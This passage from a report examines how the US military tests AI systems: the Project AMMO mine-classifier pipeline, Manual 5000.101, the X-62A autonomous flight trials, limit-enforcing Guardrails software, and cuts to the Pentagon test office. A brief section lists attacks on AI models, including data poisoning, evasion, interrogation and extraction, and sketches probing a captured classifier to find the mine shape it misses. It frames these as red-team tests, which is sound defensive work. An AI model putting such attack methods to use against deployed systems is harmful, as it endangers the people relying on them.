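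The worksheets changed much less after deployment. Vendors that reached this stage were often slow to share plans for monitoring and updating models unless the government specifically required it. Military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring, and many lacked the staff or tools to do it, so they relied on vendors to monitor themselves. As far as the unit knew, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited a deployed AI system, but the unit was working with the Navy to buy monitoring tools.

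The review does not name the individual prototypes or compare a model's performance before and after a worksheet was used. When the guidelines came out, the unit said they sped up programs and "helped avoid potential bad outcomes." John Stockton, co-founder of the participating company Quantifind, said in a statement that the guidelines helped identify potentially "show-stopping issues" early. Both claims are plausible, but neither the unit nor a vendor hoping for more contracts is neutral.

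### Project AMMO

Project AMMO, now short for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations, dealt with the problem the review had identified, keeping a model reliable after deployment. Beck and Plumb, who then headed the Defense Innovation Unit and the Chief Digital and AI Office, give the fullest official explanation in *DIU and CDAO* (2025). The Navy had found that some mine-hunting vehicles raised false alarms when they moved to a new place, a typical result of distribution shift. Correcting a model meant flying hard drives from site to site, and an update took six months.

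Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, attributes the same weakness to software built for uniform seabeds with little marine life. In cluttered coastal waters, such software has trouble telling targets from animals.

The unit posted its problem statement on May 31, 2022, according to Fiddler AI, one of the winners. In the fall it signed agreements with five companies: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. Domino wrote in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that the unit had evaluated 30 proposals.

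The companies had to build a pipeline that brought data back from the vehicles, monitored the models, retrained them quickly and compiled them for the vehicles' hardware, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*. Arize supplied monitoring and a way to group similar data, which helps developers notice new kinds of target. Domino supplied a shared platform where each of three contractor teams could see only the data it was authorized to see.

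Public accounts are vaguer about how the other three companies divided the work. Fiddler AI sells software for monitoring models, Latent AI for shrinking them to run on small computers, and Weights & Biases for keeping records of training runs. All three products would be useful in such a pipeline.

Developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory were responsible for building the mine classifiers, ExecutiveBiz reported. None of the five pipeline vendors had that job, so a vendor could meet every goal in its agreement even if the classifiers were mediocre.

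The main public demonstration took place in the fall of 2023 during an Integrated Battle Problem, a Navy exercise. According to Commander Eli Ford, an assistant program manager, the team collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and sent the updated models back to the operator. The pipeline cut update time by 97%. This is consistent with the unit's statement that updates went from six months to a few days, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days.

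The exercise was good evidence that the team could work quickly, because it completed the whole cycle while operators waited for the result. But the public accounts do not give the number of targets, the models' scores before and after retraining, or how much of those few days went to testing.

Verdict (2024) reported that all five companies had deployed their parts of the pipeline by April 2024 and that the unit announced their success memos that June, with production contracts to follow. In April 2025 Domino received $16.5 million to continue the work with the other four. The money came from a Pentagon program for buying new technology faster, and the project began to expand beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*.

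A year later, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, it awarded Domino another contract worth up to $99.7 million. The company's chief operating officer told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year" (Stone 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*). The Navy had no immediate comment.

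That "year" does not match the unit's six months. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* reports that deployment fell from six months to six days and retraining from 12 months to six days. Beck and Plumb count retraining, retesting and deployment as a single six-month process. Their account is preferable because Domino is selling the product, although the unit was also describing its own success. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a cut to six days is a 98% reduction from 12 months and a 97% reduction from six.

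Much more importantly, these accounts from the unit, Navy officers and vendors contain no detection or false-alarm rates. Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the task force involved, said the Navy had updated its models while "remaining confident in their performance," but no published figure supports this.

The closest thing to a mission result is in a 2024 Bloomberg article on gCaptain. The unit's Navy lead said the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and missions needed 10 fewer sailors and took two days less. Sailors still reviewed the images, which is an important safeguard. The shorter missions and smaller crews are real benefits if the classifier finds as many mines as the sailors did. But a classifier that wrongly discards mines also leaves fewer images to review, so a shorter mission could result from either accurate classification or missed mines.

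How much a faster update helps depends on the missing figures. Suppose the vehicles move to a new sea, where the classifier's recall drops from 90% to 60%, and they pass 100 mines at a steady rate over the next six months. If an update takes the whole six months, they find 60. If it takes six days and restores recall to 85%, they find about 84. But if the retrained model reaches only 62%, they find about 62, only two more than with the six-month update.

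The Navy has a good reason to keep its recall figures secret, since an enemy could use them to choose which mines to lay. It may well have measured recall carefully in tests it has not released. Outsiders can conclude the pipeline is fast but cannot tell how much it improved the classifiers.

### The 2026 mine challenge and other prototypes

The unit has published performance targets for mine detection. The Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* describes a 2026 contest for complete vehicles that the unit ran with the Navy. For vehicles that look for mines on the seabed, the notice listed a preferred classification probability of at least 60% and a preferred false-alarm probability of at most 40%. Vendors were to bring vehicles representative of their production models to a Navy warfare center, which would place dummy mines in the water. The government would then lead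 the analysis. *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* (Ceder, 2026) lists the winners as BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn Systems.

This is a better testing arrangement than any in AMMO's public record, because the government chose the site, placed the targets and analyzed the results. The testing is not fully independent, since the Navy is also the customer, but the Navy has good reason to want accurate results because it has ships to protect.

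The targets are loose, and the notice does not define "probability of false alarm." If it means the share of harmless objects that a vehicle flags, then among 1,000 objects that include 10 mines, a vehicle that just met both targets would find 6 mines and raise 396 false alarms. If it means the share of alarms that are wrong, the vehicle would find the same 6 mines but raise 4 false alarms. A separate track for vehicles that destroy mines required them to reject 95% of seabed clutter, which would leave about 50 false alarms in the same example. A success metric in a prototype agreement needs a formula as well as a number, or the two sides may disagree on whether the product passed.

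The Harmonious Rook project uses machine learning and commercial data to detect deliberate disruption of satellite navigation. Officials told GAO that three of its four prototypes were in use and supported operations in several organizations. Continued use suggests that people find the alerts valuable, but it doesn't show how many disruptions the software misses. The partners could estimate that by checking how much of the jamming in the military's own exercises the software detects, since they know when and where that jamming happens.

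In Project Common Operational Database, three vendors met the goals for a database that helps unmanned vessels work over poor communication links, according to ExecutiveGov's *Defense Innovation Unit Announces Results of Maritime AI Project*. The unit presented this as an AI project, but a database can pass data reliably between vessels whose classifiers are wrong. As with AMMO's pipeline, success in supporting AI does not show that the AI works.

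### Early field use as a test

Supporters of rapid prototyping can reasonably argue that early use in the field is the best test. Test planners cannot foresee every seabed, and AMMO exists because vehicles ran into conditions that their models handled badly. Beck and Plumb want troops to practice with AI every day, partly to document its failures. A prototype also costs little compared with a major weapon, and the original AMMO contracts were capped at $7.5 million. Sailors still checked the images. Waiting years for a perfect test would have left crews with the older process, which had its own dangers.

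The argument is strongest for errors that users notice. When a classifier flags a rock as a mine, a sailor or diver checks it and discovers the error. A missed mine usually goes unnoticed, which is probably why the problem the Navy reported was false alarms. Months of field use could reduce false alarms while misses increased, and everyone involved might believe the model had improved.

Testers can still measure misses during field use if someone knows the right answers. For example, placing dummy mines at recorded positions in an exercise like the one in 2023 would let them test detection as well as speed.

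Critics of the prototype process can point out that the people who set its success criteria want the project to succeed. The vendor wants a production contract, the unit has long counted such contracts as a sign of success, and the official who judges the prototype can accept an unexpected benefit in place of the agreed result. The partner has a stronger interest in a product that works, and GAO found that partners supplied more than 90% of the money. But a partner that has spent two years on a prototype may be reluctant to call it a failure. GAO's figures are not enough to determine whether these interests bias the judgment of prototypes, because a prototype may fail to reach production either because it was bad or because it lacked funding.

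Weak criteria do little harm when a prototype is small and people check its output. They become more dangerous as the Navy buys more vehicles, removes sailors from the process or uses the same pipeline for other weapons. The best time for a stricter test is therefore before the first production contract, when the partner knows what the product can do and the vendor still has a strong reason to fix its faults.

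Beck and Plumb already expect vendors to deliver evaluation data with their models, so that the government can check later versions for regressions. That data would help with such a test, but the vendor chose the examples, so the Navy would also need withheld data of its own, covering the waters where it plans to use the vehicles. The test would not need to take years, since the schedule for the 2026 challenge allowed five weeks for trials in the water and two for analysis.

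## Testing the whole system: simulation, flight trials and operational test agencies

A mine classifier can do well on images withheld from training and still fail at sea, because the vehicle also depends on its computer, its sonar and the crew who act on its alarms.

### How a good model can make a bad system

Compressing a model to run on a small computer can change its outputs, and even if they remain correct, the model may be too slow. Suppose the vehicle's sonar produces an image every 10 seconds and the classifier takes 12 seconds to process each one. The classifier can then process only five of every six images. If each mine appears in only one image, recall falls from 90% on the test bench to 75% on the vehicle.

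Connections between components can fail too. In 2025, a prototype sensor that prepares network traffic for AI analysis ran during Cyber Yankee, a two-week National Guard exercise with more than 300 participants. Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* that the sensor's computer easily kept up with the data it received, but the sensor lost data when network problems limited the ports that copied traffic to it. A laboratory test on recorded traffic would not have exposed this weakness.

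Operators can also lose some of the benefit of a good model. Suppose a sailor who reviews every sonar image unaided finds 80% of the mines. The Navy adds a classifier that flags 90% of the mines, and the sailor now looks only at the objects it flags, recognizing 80% of the mines among them. Together they find 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the mines, fewer than either would find alone. If the sailor kept reviewing every image and the crew acted on a detection by either the sailor or the classifier, they would find 98%, provided the errors were independent. But that would save no labor and cause more false alarms.

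Testers can find where performance drops by measuring it at each stage. If the slow computer and the sailor's review both reduce recall, it might be 90% on the bench, 75% on the vehicle and 60% after the review. An operational test alone would show only the 60%, and the program might retrain the model when it needed a faster computer. CDAO's four separate test frameworks allow this kind of diagnosis. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures of a module may not match operational performance.

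### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which sets the dataset rules described earlier, requires tests of the model as part of the system but makes tests of the model alone optional. Operational test agencies must examine how the model interacts with other components and with its users, and what would happen if it made an error. If a system contains several models, the test strategy must consider each one and their combined results.

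The agencies decide how much to test using a *mission-based risk assessment*, which considers what a failure would do to the mission and the people on it. For example, missing a mine matters less in a first survey that other vehicles will repeat than in a channel that a troop ship is about to use. The second mission justifies many more trials, even with the same model. But a program in a hurry could use a favorable assessment to justify fewer trials, and some of the assessment's estimates are made before anyone has tested the system.

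Simulation can cover rare or dangerous conditions that testers cannot safely create. Under the manual, testers may use it to complement live data after checking that it accurately represents the system and its surroundings. According to DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025), for example, a simulator let testers fly the F-35 fighter against dense enemy defenses that they could not reproduce in open air.

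Validating a simulation costs money, though. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

The manual's live-fire section requires tests against four kinds of attack on AI:

- *Data poisoning* corrupts the data used to train or test a model.
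- *Evasion* alters an input to fool the model.
- *Interrogation* uses repeated queries to learn about it.
- *Extraction* usually means copying a model or recovering its training data. The manual's glossary instead defines it as retrieving information from data with AI, which describes ordinary analysis.

An enemy that captured one of the Navy's vehicles could combine interrogation and evasion by showing the classifier sonar images of 200 possible mine shapes and building the shape that the classifier misses most often. Testers can try this before an enemy does by giving mock attackers a working vehicle for a few weeks. If the classifier's recall on the shape they choose is low, that figure would be a better estimate of wartime performance than its average recall on existing mines.

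Testing continues after the system enters service. The program manager must write a plan that specifies which changes will trigger new operational tests. The test organizations must make it possible to detect drift promptly and must support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version. These requirements fill part of the gap that Lugo and Davis found in the rules for updating models. But the manual gives no limit for acceptable drift, so each program has to set its own.

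### Testing the crew with the machine

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it is operating outside its expected limits, and whether users notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. Testers must also evaluate "confidence between the user and the DoD system", although more confidence is not always better.

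Consider three crews using the classifier in a channel with 10 mines among 1,000 contacts. It flags 9 of the mines and about 50 harmless objects. The crews send divers only to the alarms they accept:

| Crew | Real mines accepted | False alarms accepted | Mines sent to divers | Wasted dives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too trusting | 98% | 90% | 8.8 | 45 |
| Too suspicious | 60% | 10% | 5.4 | 5 |
| Discriminating | 92% | 25% | 8.3 | 12 |

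The classifier's scores would be the same for all three crews. On average, the discriminating crew misses about half a mine more than the too trusting crew but saves about 33 dives. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many dives the Navy can make and what a missed mine might damage.

To measure this, testers can give crews recorded missions with known answers, including some in which the classifier makes serious mistakes. Other crews should work through the same missions without the classifier. The number of crews matters more than the number of alarms, because 100 answers from one sailor show little about how other sailors would behave.

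The Pentagon test office says surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys measure trust less well, because a sailor may report being skeptical and still accept nearly every alarm.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, tried a more direct method. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes test pilots in L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. Researchers looked for signs that the pilots trusted an AI agent to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. These signs are difficult to interpret because hard turns can also raise a pilot's heart rate. A useful check would be to count how often pilots take back control and assess whether they were right to.

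### What the manual leaves out

The Department of Defense manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until methods for testing them mature. Systems that use these techniques must still follow the general rules for operational testing, but the manual gives their testers no AI-specific procedures.

Many systems will combine techniques the manual covers with techniques it doesn't. A vehicle might use supervised learning to recognize mines and reinforcement learning to steer around them. Its testers would have detailed procedures for the classifier but none for the steering. The manual also tells test planners to consider hallucinations, an error mainly associated with the generative models it excludes.

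Excluding these techniques was reasonable in 2024 if the alternative was to require tests that nobody knew how to run. The Pentagon test office called the manual an "initial starting point" for developing good practice, even for the techniques it covers. In March 2026, the office said it and its partners would overhaul test policies and manuals.

### The X-62A flights

The most thoroughly documented public trials of a complete system with learned components involve reinforcement learning, which the manual excludes. The trials used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and since a recent upgrade they can also let AI agents fly it. Air-combat agents of this kind usually learn by practicing in simulation and receiving rewards for good results.

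DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution program in 2019 and first tested its agents in simulation. In August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The program had planned to fly the agents on small aircraft next, but it went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more. Having a safety pilot on board made skipping that step less risky.

The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that its own air-combat program and DARPA's shared the first 12 flights, from December 1 to 16, 2022. The laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent at long range, while DARPA's agents fought computer-generated opponents in dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's program, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. An agent can learn to exploit details of a simulator that do not match real aircraft, and more training in the same simulator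 would not correct this.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive maneuvers, moved to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose approaches. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision, which leaves a safety pilot little time to notice a mistake and react.

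By then, the team had completed 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (DefenseScoop, 2024) quotes a Defense Department update that also gives 21 flights. Neither article explains how many of the 12 shared flights in December are among the 21. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much the agents changed, since retraining can alter an agent's behavior without changing any code.

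The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily during three periods of flying. Engineers could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits this speed to the aircraft's "safety trip" system, which let the team fly new agents without raising airworthiness or safety problems. Engineers do not have to prove each new agent safe before it flies, as long as the system that stops dangerous maneuvers stays the same.

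Changing the agents frequently is a sensible way to do research, but it limits what the 21 flights show about any single agent. The flights are better evidence for the test method and the safety system. An agent meant for regular use would need a long series of flights in its final form.

The published results were good. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and the agents broke none of the training rules in that campaign. However, the department did not tell DefenseScoop who won the dogfights. In December 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said of DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed combat that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear whether he meant the flights or simulations.

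The purpose of this work was to learn how to test the agents, as the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, emphasized. Highly trained test pilots oversaw the agents, and none of the work was an operational test. Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the school, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military route for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems.

### Software that enforces limits

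*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the safety of similar planned flight tests, in which an aircraft controlled by a neural network would follow another aircraft. The team would try every scenario in simulation before flying it, separate software would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would take over as a last resort. The aircraft would also stay far enough apart for a pilot to recover from a mistake. The analysis covers only a demonstration, and an operational system would need a broader one.

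In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Guardrails, a newer kind of limit-enforcing software, on the X-62A. Guardrails takes control gradually, whereas older systems usually take over completely when a collision is near. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup maneuver, such as a return to level flight. It then finds the point on that path where the aircraft would come closest to breaking a limit, and checks that the path ends in a state known to be safe. Suppose the altitude floor is 10,000 feet and the jet is diving through 12,000. If a pull-up started now would bottom out at 10,600 feet, the safety margin is 600 feet. As this margin shrinks, a number λ rises from 0 to 1, and the software mixes the two commands:

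command to aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

At λ = 0, the pilot has full control, and at λ = 1 the backup maneuver replaces the pilot's command.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software kept the jet within limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was human, so these flights did not show how the software would work with a learned agent. Fourteen successes are also weak statistical evidence on their own. If the scenarios had been independent random trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate was above about 81%. The pilot's attempts to break the limits make the result more convincing, and a mathematical proof supports the method, but the proof applies to the real jet only if the software's model of the aircraft is accurate enough.

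Gradual control also makes an agent's results harder to interpret. Suppose an agent never went below the altitude floor, but λ was above zero for 30% of the flight. The software may have prevented several violations, so the clean record does not show that the agent learned the rule. Testers should record how often the software intervened and how strongly.

Software of this kind can enforce only limits that engineers can express mathematically, such as altitude, distance from other aircraft and some rules about where a weapon may point. It could keep the Navy's vehicle off the seabed but could not stop the classifier from labeling a mine as a rock, because nobody can write a formula for what every mine looks like. To catch such errors, the Navy still needs a second source of evidence, such as a sailor or a different sensor.

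### Missile evasion and live sensors

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America reported that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. If real aircraft respond to commands after 0.15 seconds, for example, engineers might vary the delay from 0.05 to 0.3 seconds so that the agent cannot rely on one exact value. This method helps only with the differences between simulation and real flight that engineers think to vary.

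The best agents advanced through increasingly realistic simulations, and at least five reached the final stage of about six flights. A crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent respond to a simulated missile. The crew took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin counted more than 100 test points and said the agents' skills transferred robustly from simulation to flight, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

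Participants from the Air Force and Lockheed Martin agreed that the transfer worked, but Aerospace America gives no figures. A simple way to measure it would be to run each scenario from the same starting conditions in simulation and in the air, then compare the missile's miss distances. The average difference would show whether the simulator was too optimistic, and the largest differences would show where it was least reliable.

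The agents sometimes flew in ways that fighter pilots did not recognize. One turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. An unusual maneuver may be very effective against a missile, and crew discomfort is not a concern in an uncrewed aircraft. But a human flying alongside might not be able to predict the maneuver, so a test of a mixed formation would have to measure predictability as well as survival.

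The X-62A trials only partly represented combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors, operate in contested environments or face uncooperative adversaries. It also argues that testing on this one aircraft is too slow and expensive to support plans to deliver more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft.

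A 2026 campaign, Have Heat, dealt with the first limitation. The X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. The agent had to work with a real sensor's errors and delays instead of perfect target data from a simulator. An outsider would need the number of attempts to calculate a success rate.

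Uncrewed aircraft will eventually have to fly without a safety pilot. CNAS recommends adapting test safety policies to such systems, because a crash may be expensive but would not endanger a crew. This could allow riskier tests over an empty range, but it would not justify the same risks near crewed aircraft, where the limit-enforcing software would have to work without a human backup on board.

### The guidebook on autonomous systems

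The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook gives advice on developmental testing of autonomous systems, while Manual 5000.101 sets requirements for operational tests. The manual excludes some systems because of how they learn, including those that use reinforcement learning, such as the X-62A's agents. The guidebook's subject still includes these agents because they can make decisions without human intervention.

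The guidebook gives more space to Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, than to any other policy it reviews. The directive requires realistic testing, and it requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies. A team testing an armed drone that uses a supervised classifier would need the guidebook during development and the manual for the operational test.

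### What the Pentagon test office has published

The Pentagon test office's annual reports contain few results that isolate a learned component. In fiscal 2025, the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Common reasons for the shortfalls were missing tests before early fielding, test systems that differed from the fielded ones, and poor simulations. The office could assess operational effectiveness for 11 systems and rated four of them effective. These figures cover all kinds of systems, so they do not show whether learned components do better or worse than the rest.

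Maven Smart System, the command software that grew out of Project Maven, does not appear in the table of contents of the fiscal 2024 or 2025 report. The military may still have tested it and kept the results classified.

Inspectors general have also examined Maven. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) says they would assess how effectively the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, had integrated the program. The public listing for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* shows that the result, including its single recommendation, is classified, so outsiders cannot learn from the evaluation how well Maven works.

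The test office also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The office's annual report lists the title and the status, "Complete", but no findings.

In fiscal 2021, the Navy ran an initial operational test of the Unmanned Influence Sweep System, an uncrewed minesweeping craft. DOT&E, which had not yet finished its analysis, reported that the craft set off simulated mines but had problems that affected its effectiveness and suitability. The craft follows tracks planned in advance, so the test provides little evidence about learned components.

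The Marine Corps tested five prototypes of an armed vessel in fiscal 2023. At first DOT&E could not judge their performance because the analysis was unfinished, according to its *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)*. In a later entry, DOT&E wrote that the test was adequate for observing the prototypes but was never meant to determine whether they were effective. The Marine Corps ended the vessel's middle-tier program in September 2023, and DOT&E removed it from oversight the following March. The Marine Corps intends to bring the vessel back in fiscal 2027 on the slower pathway for major systems.

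Knifefish is an underwater vehicle that hunts for mines. After each mission, software classifies the objects in its sonar data. Inside Defense reported that the test office criticized the Navy for testing Knifefish in "areas and environments similar to those" where its developers had trained and tuned that software. Good results there would show that the system works in familiar waters, but they could greatly overstate its performance elsewhere.

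The criticism also shows why an operational test needs people who understand how developers trained the model. A trial with a real vehicle, real water and realistic mines could convince sailors and ordinary test staff, and only someone who compared the test sites with the training sites would notice the problem. The Navy could avoid it by having the operational test agency choose the test sites after the developers finish training, and by including at least one seabed that the training data do not cover.

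## Independent oversight and the case for speed

The Pentagon test office, which criticized the Knifefish trials, had not built the vehicle and gained nothing from its success. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its staff, arguing that it duplicated others' work and slowed weapons delivery. The evidence on what delays weapons only partly supports his argument.

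### What an independent tester adds

An independent tester controls the design of the test, including which trials count. Suppose the Navy requires its mine classifier to find 90% of the mines, and the classifier finds 82 of 100 dummy mines. The contractor blames 10 of the 18 misses on a faulty sonar cable and drops them from the count, which raises the score to 82 ÷ 90, or 91%. But if the cable was faulty, the successes from those runs are suspect too. If those runs covered 50 mines and the classifier found 40 of them, excluding the runs entirely gives a score of 42 ÷ 50, or 84%.

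The contractor may believe the 91% figure. An independent tester would write the exclusion rule before the trial and ask how often cables fail at sea.

The tester also needs the raw data, because nobody could work out the 84% from a summary that gives only the final score. Greg Zacharias, the test office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said the office's job was to check a test's design, its execution and whether the data support the analysis, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

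A program must also be unable to suppress the findings. The service test agencies answer to the chief of their service, who may badly want the system. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, told the magazine that the Air Force's agency may lack the influence to get a weakness fixed. The test office's annual report has more influence because Congress and the press read it.

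### What oversight costs

The test office had about $388.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to the magazine. Much of it went to outside experts, especially at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center. The office runs no tests, so that sum leaves out most of the cost of ranges, ships and crews. Simulation doesn't always make testing cheaper. When the Navy planned to test how the aircraft carrier *Gerald Ford* withstands underwater explosions, a simulation would have cost about three times as much as the real explosions, according to the *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon.

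Oversight also takes time. Zacharias said a test plan for a major program has to go through many drafts. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, called the office useful but "burdensome" and thought scaling it back might make some sense. It is hard to find good public figures on how many days the office's reviews add to a program, which weakens the arguments both for and against the cuts.

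### The 2025 reorganization

Hegseth's memo of May 27, 2025 cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. It also eliminated all but one senior executive position and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

News reports describe the cut as anything from half the office to four-fifths of it, mainly because they count different things:

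| What the source counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts, including vacancies | 126 | 30 |
| Civilians and military personnel in post | 94 | 46 |
| Staff plus contractors, by Zacharias's rough estimate | About 250 or more | An 80% cut |

The 94 people in post were 82 civilians and 12 military members, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The planned 46 were 30 civilians, 15 military members and one senior executive. By that count the office lost about half its people, while its authorized civilian posts fell by 76%, from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 civilian posts were filled, 24 more than Military Times' count of 82. The two figures may come from different dates.

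The office has since recovered a little. It had 45 authorized civilian posts by January 2026, according to GAO's review of June 2026.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts don't account for all of the drop. Military Times reports that some programs had finished testing, some had merged or been canceled, and the office judged that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the load on each person grew. The office had about two listed programs per authorized civilian post before the memo, nearly six when it had the fewest posts, and almost four in January 2026, with much less help from contractors.

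Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the fast programs in the middle tier of acquisition, but in February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require such oversight.

The action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, work outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractors left, because the Institute for Defense Analyses managed the data store. Some had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work. The office's deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. Lower-ranking action officers now do the deputies' jobs in addition to their own.

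GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not report a case of this happening. The lack of a reported case is only mildly reassuring, because the people most likely to document one have left.

It is harder to tell how much AI expertise the office lost. GAO identified a gap in electronic warfare, and there is no public count of the AI specialists who left. But the reorganization abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, a natural place for AI test policy, less than a year before the office announced the overhaul of its manuals. The office did rebuild its cyber unit from five posts to nine, which may help with tests of attacks on AI.

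The reason for the cuts is also in dispute. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant work. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, was at least part of the reason. The department could weaken the sources' account by publishing the review. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked for the supporting analysis in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A 2026 spending law had separately required the department to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of the law's passage, but the department had not delivered the report by May.

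### The case for speed

Testing delays the protection that a new weapon can provide. According to GAO, major programs now take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability, up from about 10 in 2019. In that time an enemy can change its weapons, so the final test may measure a system against threats that its designers were not required to consider. The Defense Science Board found that this mismatch can add significantly to a program's cost and schedule.

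Software makes the problem worse. When the board studied Kessel Run, the Air Force software factory, the unit was releasing software about once a week and could put a change into live use about eight hours after deciding to write the code. Operational testers often judged the software against requirements that no longer matched what users needed. The unit routinely released software before formal testing was complete, then fixed the bugs that users reported. The board noted that this work was not safety-critical. For a scheduling tool, fixing bugs quickly in service is probably better than running a long test.

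Reformers can also point to duplication. A contractor tests a system, government developmental testers and then operational testers test it again, and the Pentagon test office reviews the plans and results. The office also took on live-fire testing in about 1995, work on joint tactics in 2004 and later a role in assessing cyber weaknesses. Zacharias acknowledged that it performed "unstated functions," such as spreading new test methods among the services, and he thought the services lacked the staff to do this themselves.

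Hegseth made the moral argument for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department should accept more flawed purchases so that fewer troops have to fight with old equipment.

This can be the right choice, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the Navy encounters 10 mines a month and its current method finds 7. A new classifier has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it finds 9, and a 20% chance of being poor, in which case it finds 4. If the Navy fields it immediately and keeps it for two years, the expected number of mines found is

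24 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4) = 192

Suppose instead that the Navy keeps the old method during a reliable test of *t* months, then fields the classifier only if it is good:

7*t* + (24 − *t*) × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7) = 206.4 − 1.6*t*

A three-month test leads to about 202 mines found, 10 more than immediate fielding. A twelve-month test leads to about 187, which is 5 fewer than immediate fielding. A nine-month test leads to the same number as immediate fielding, so a slow test can cause more deaths than it prevents.

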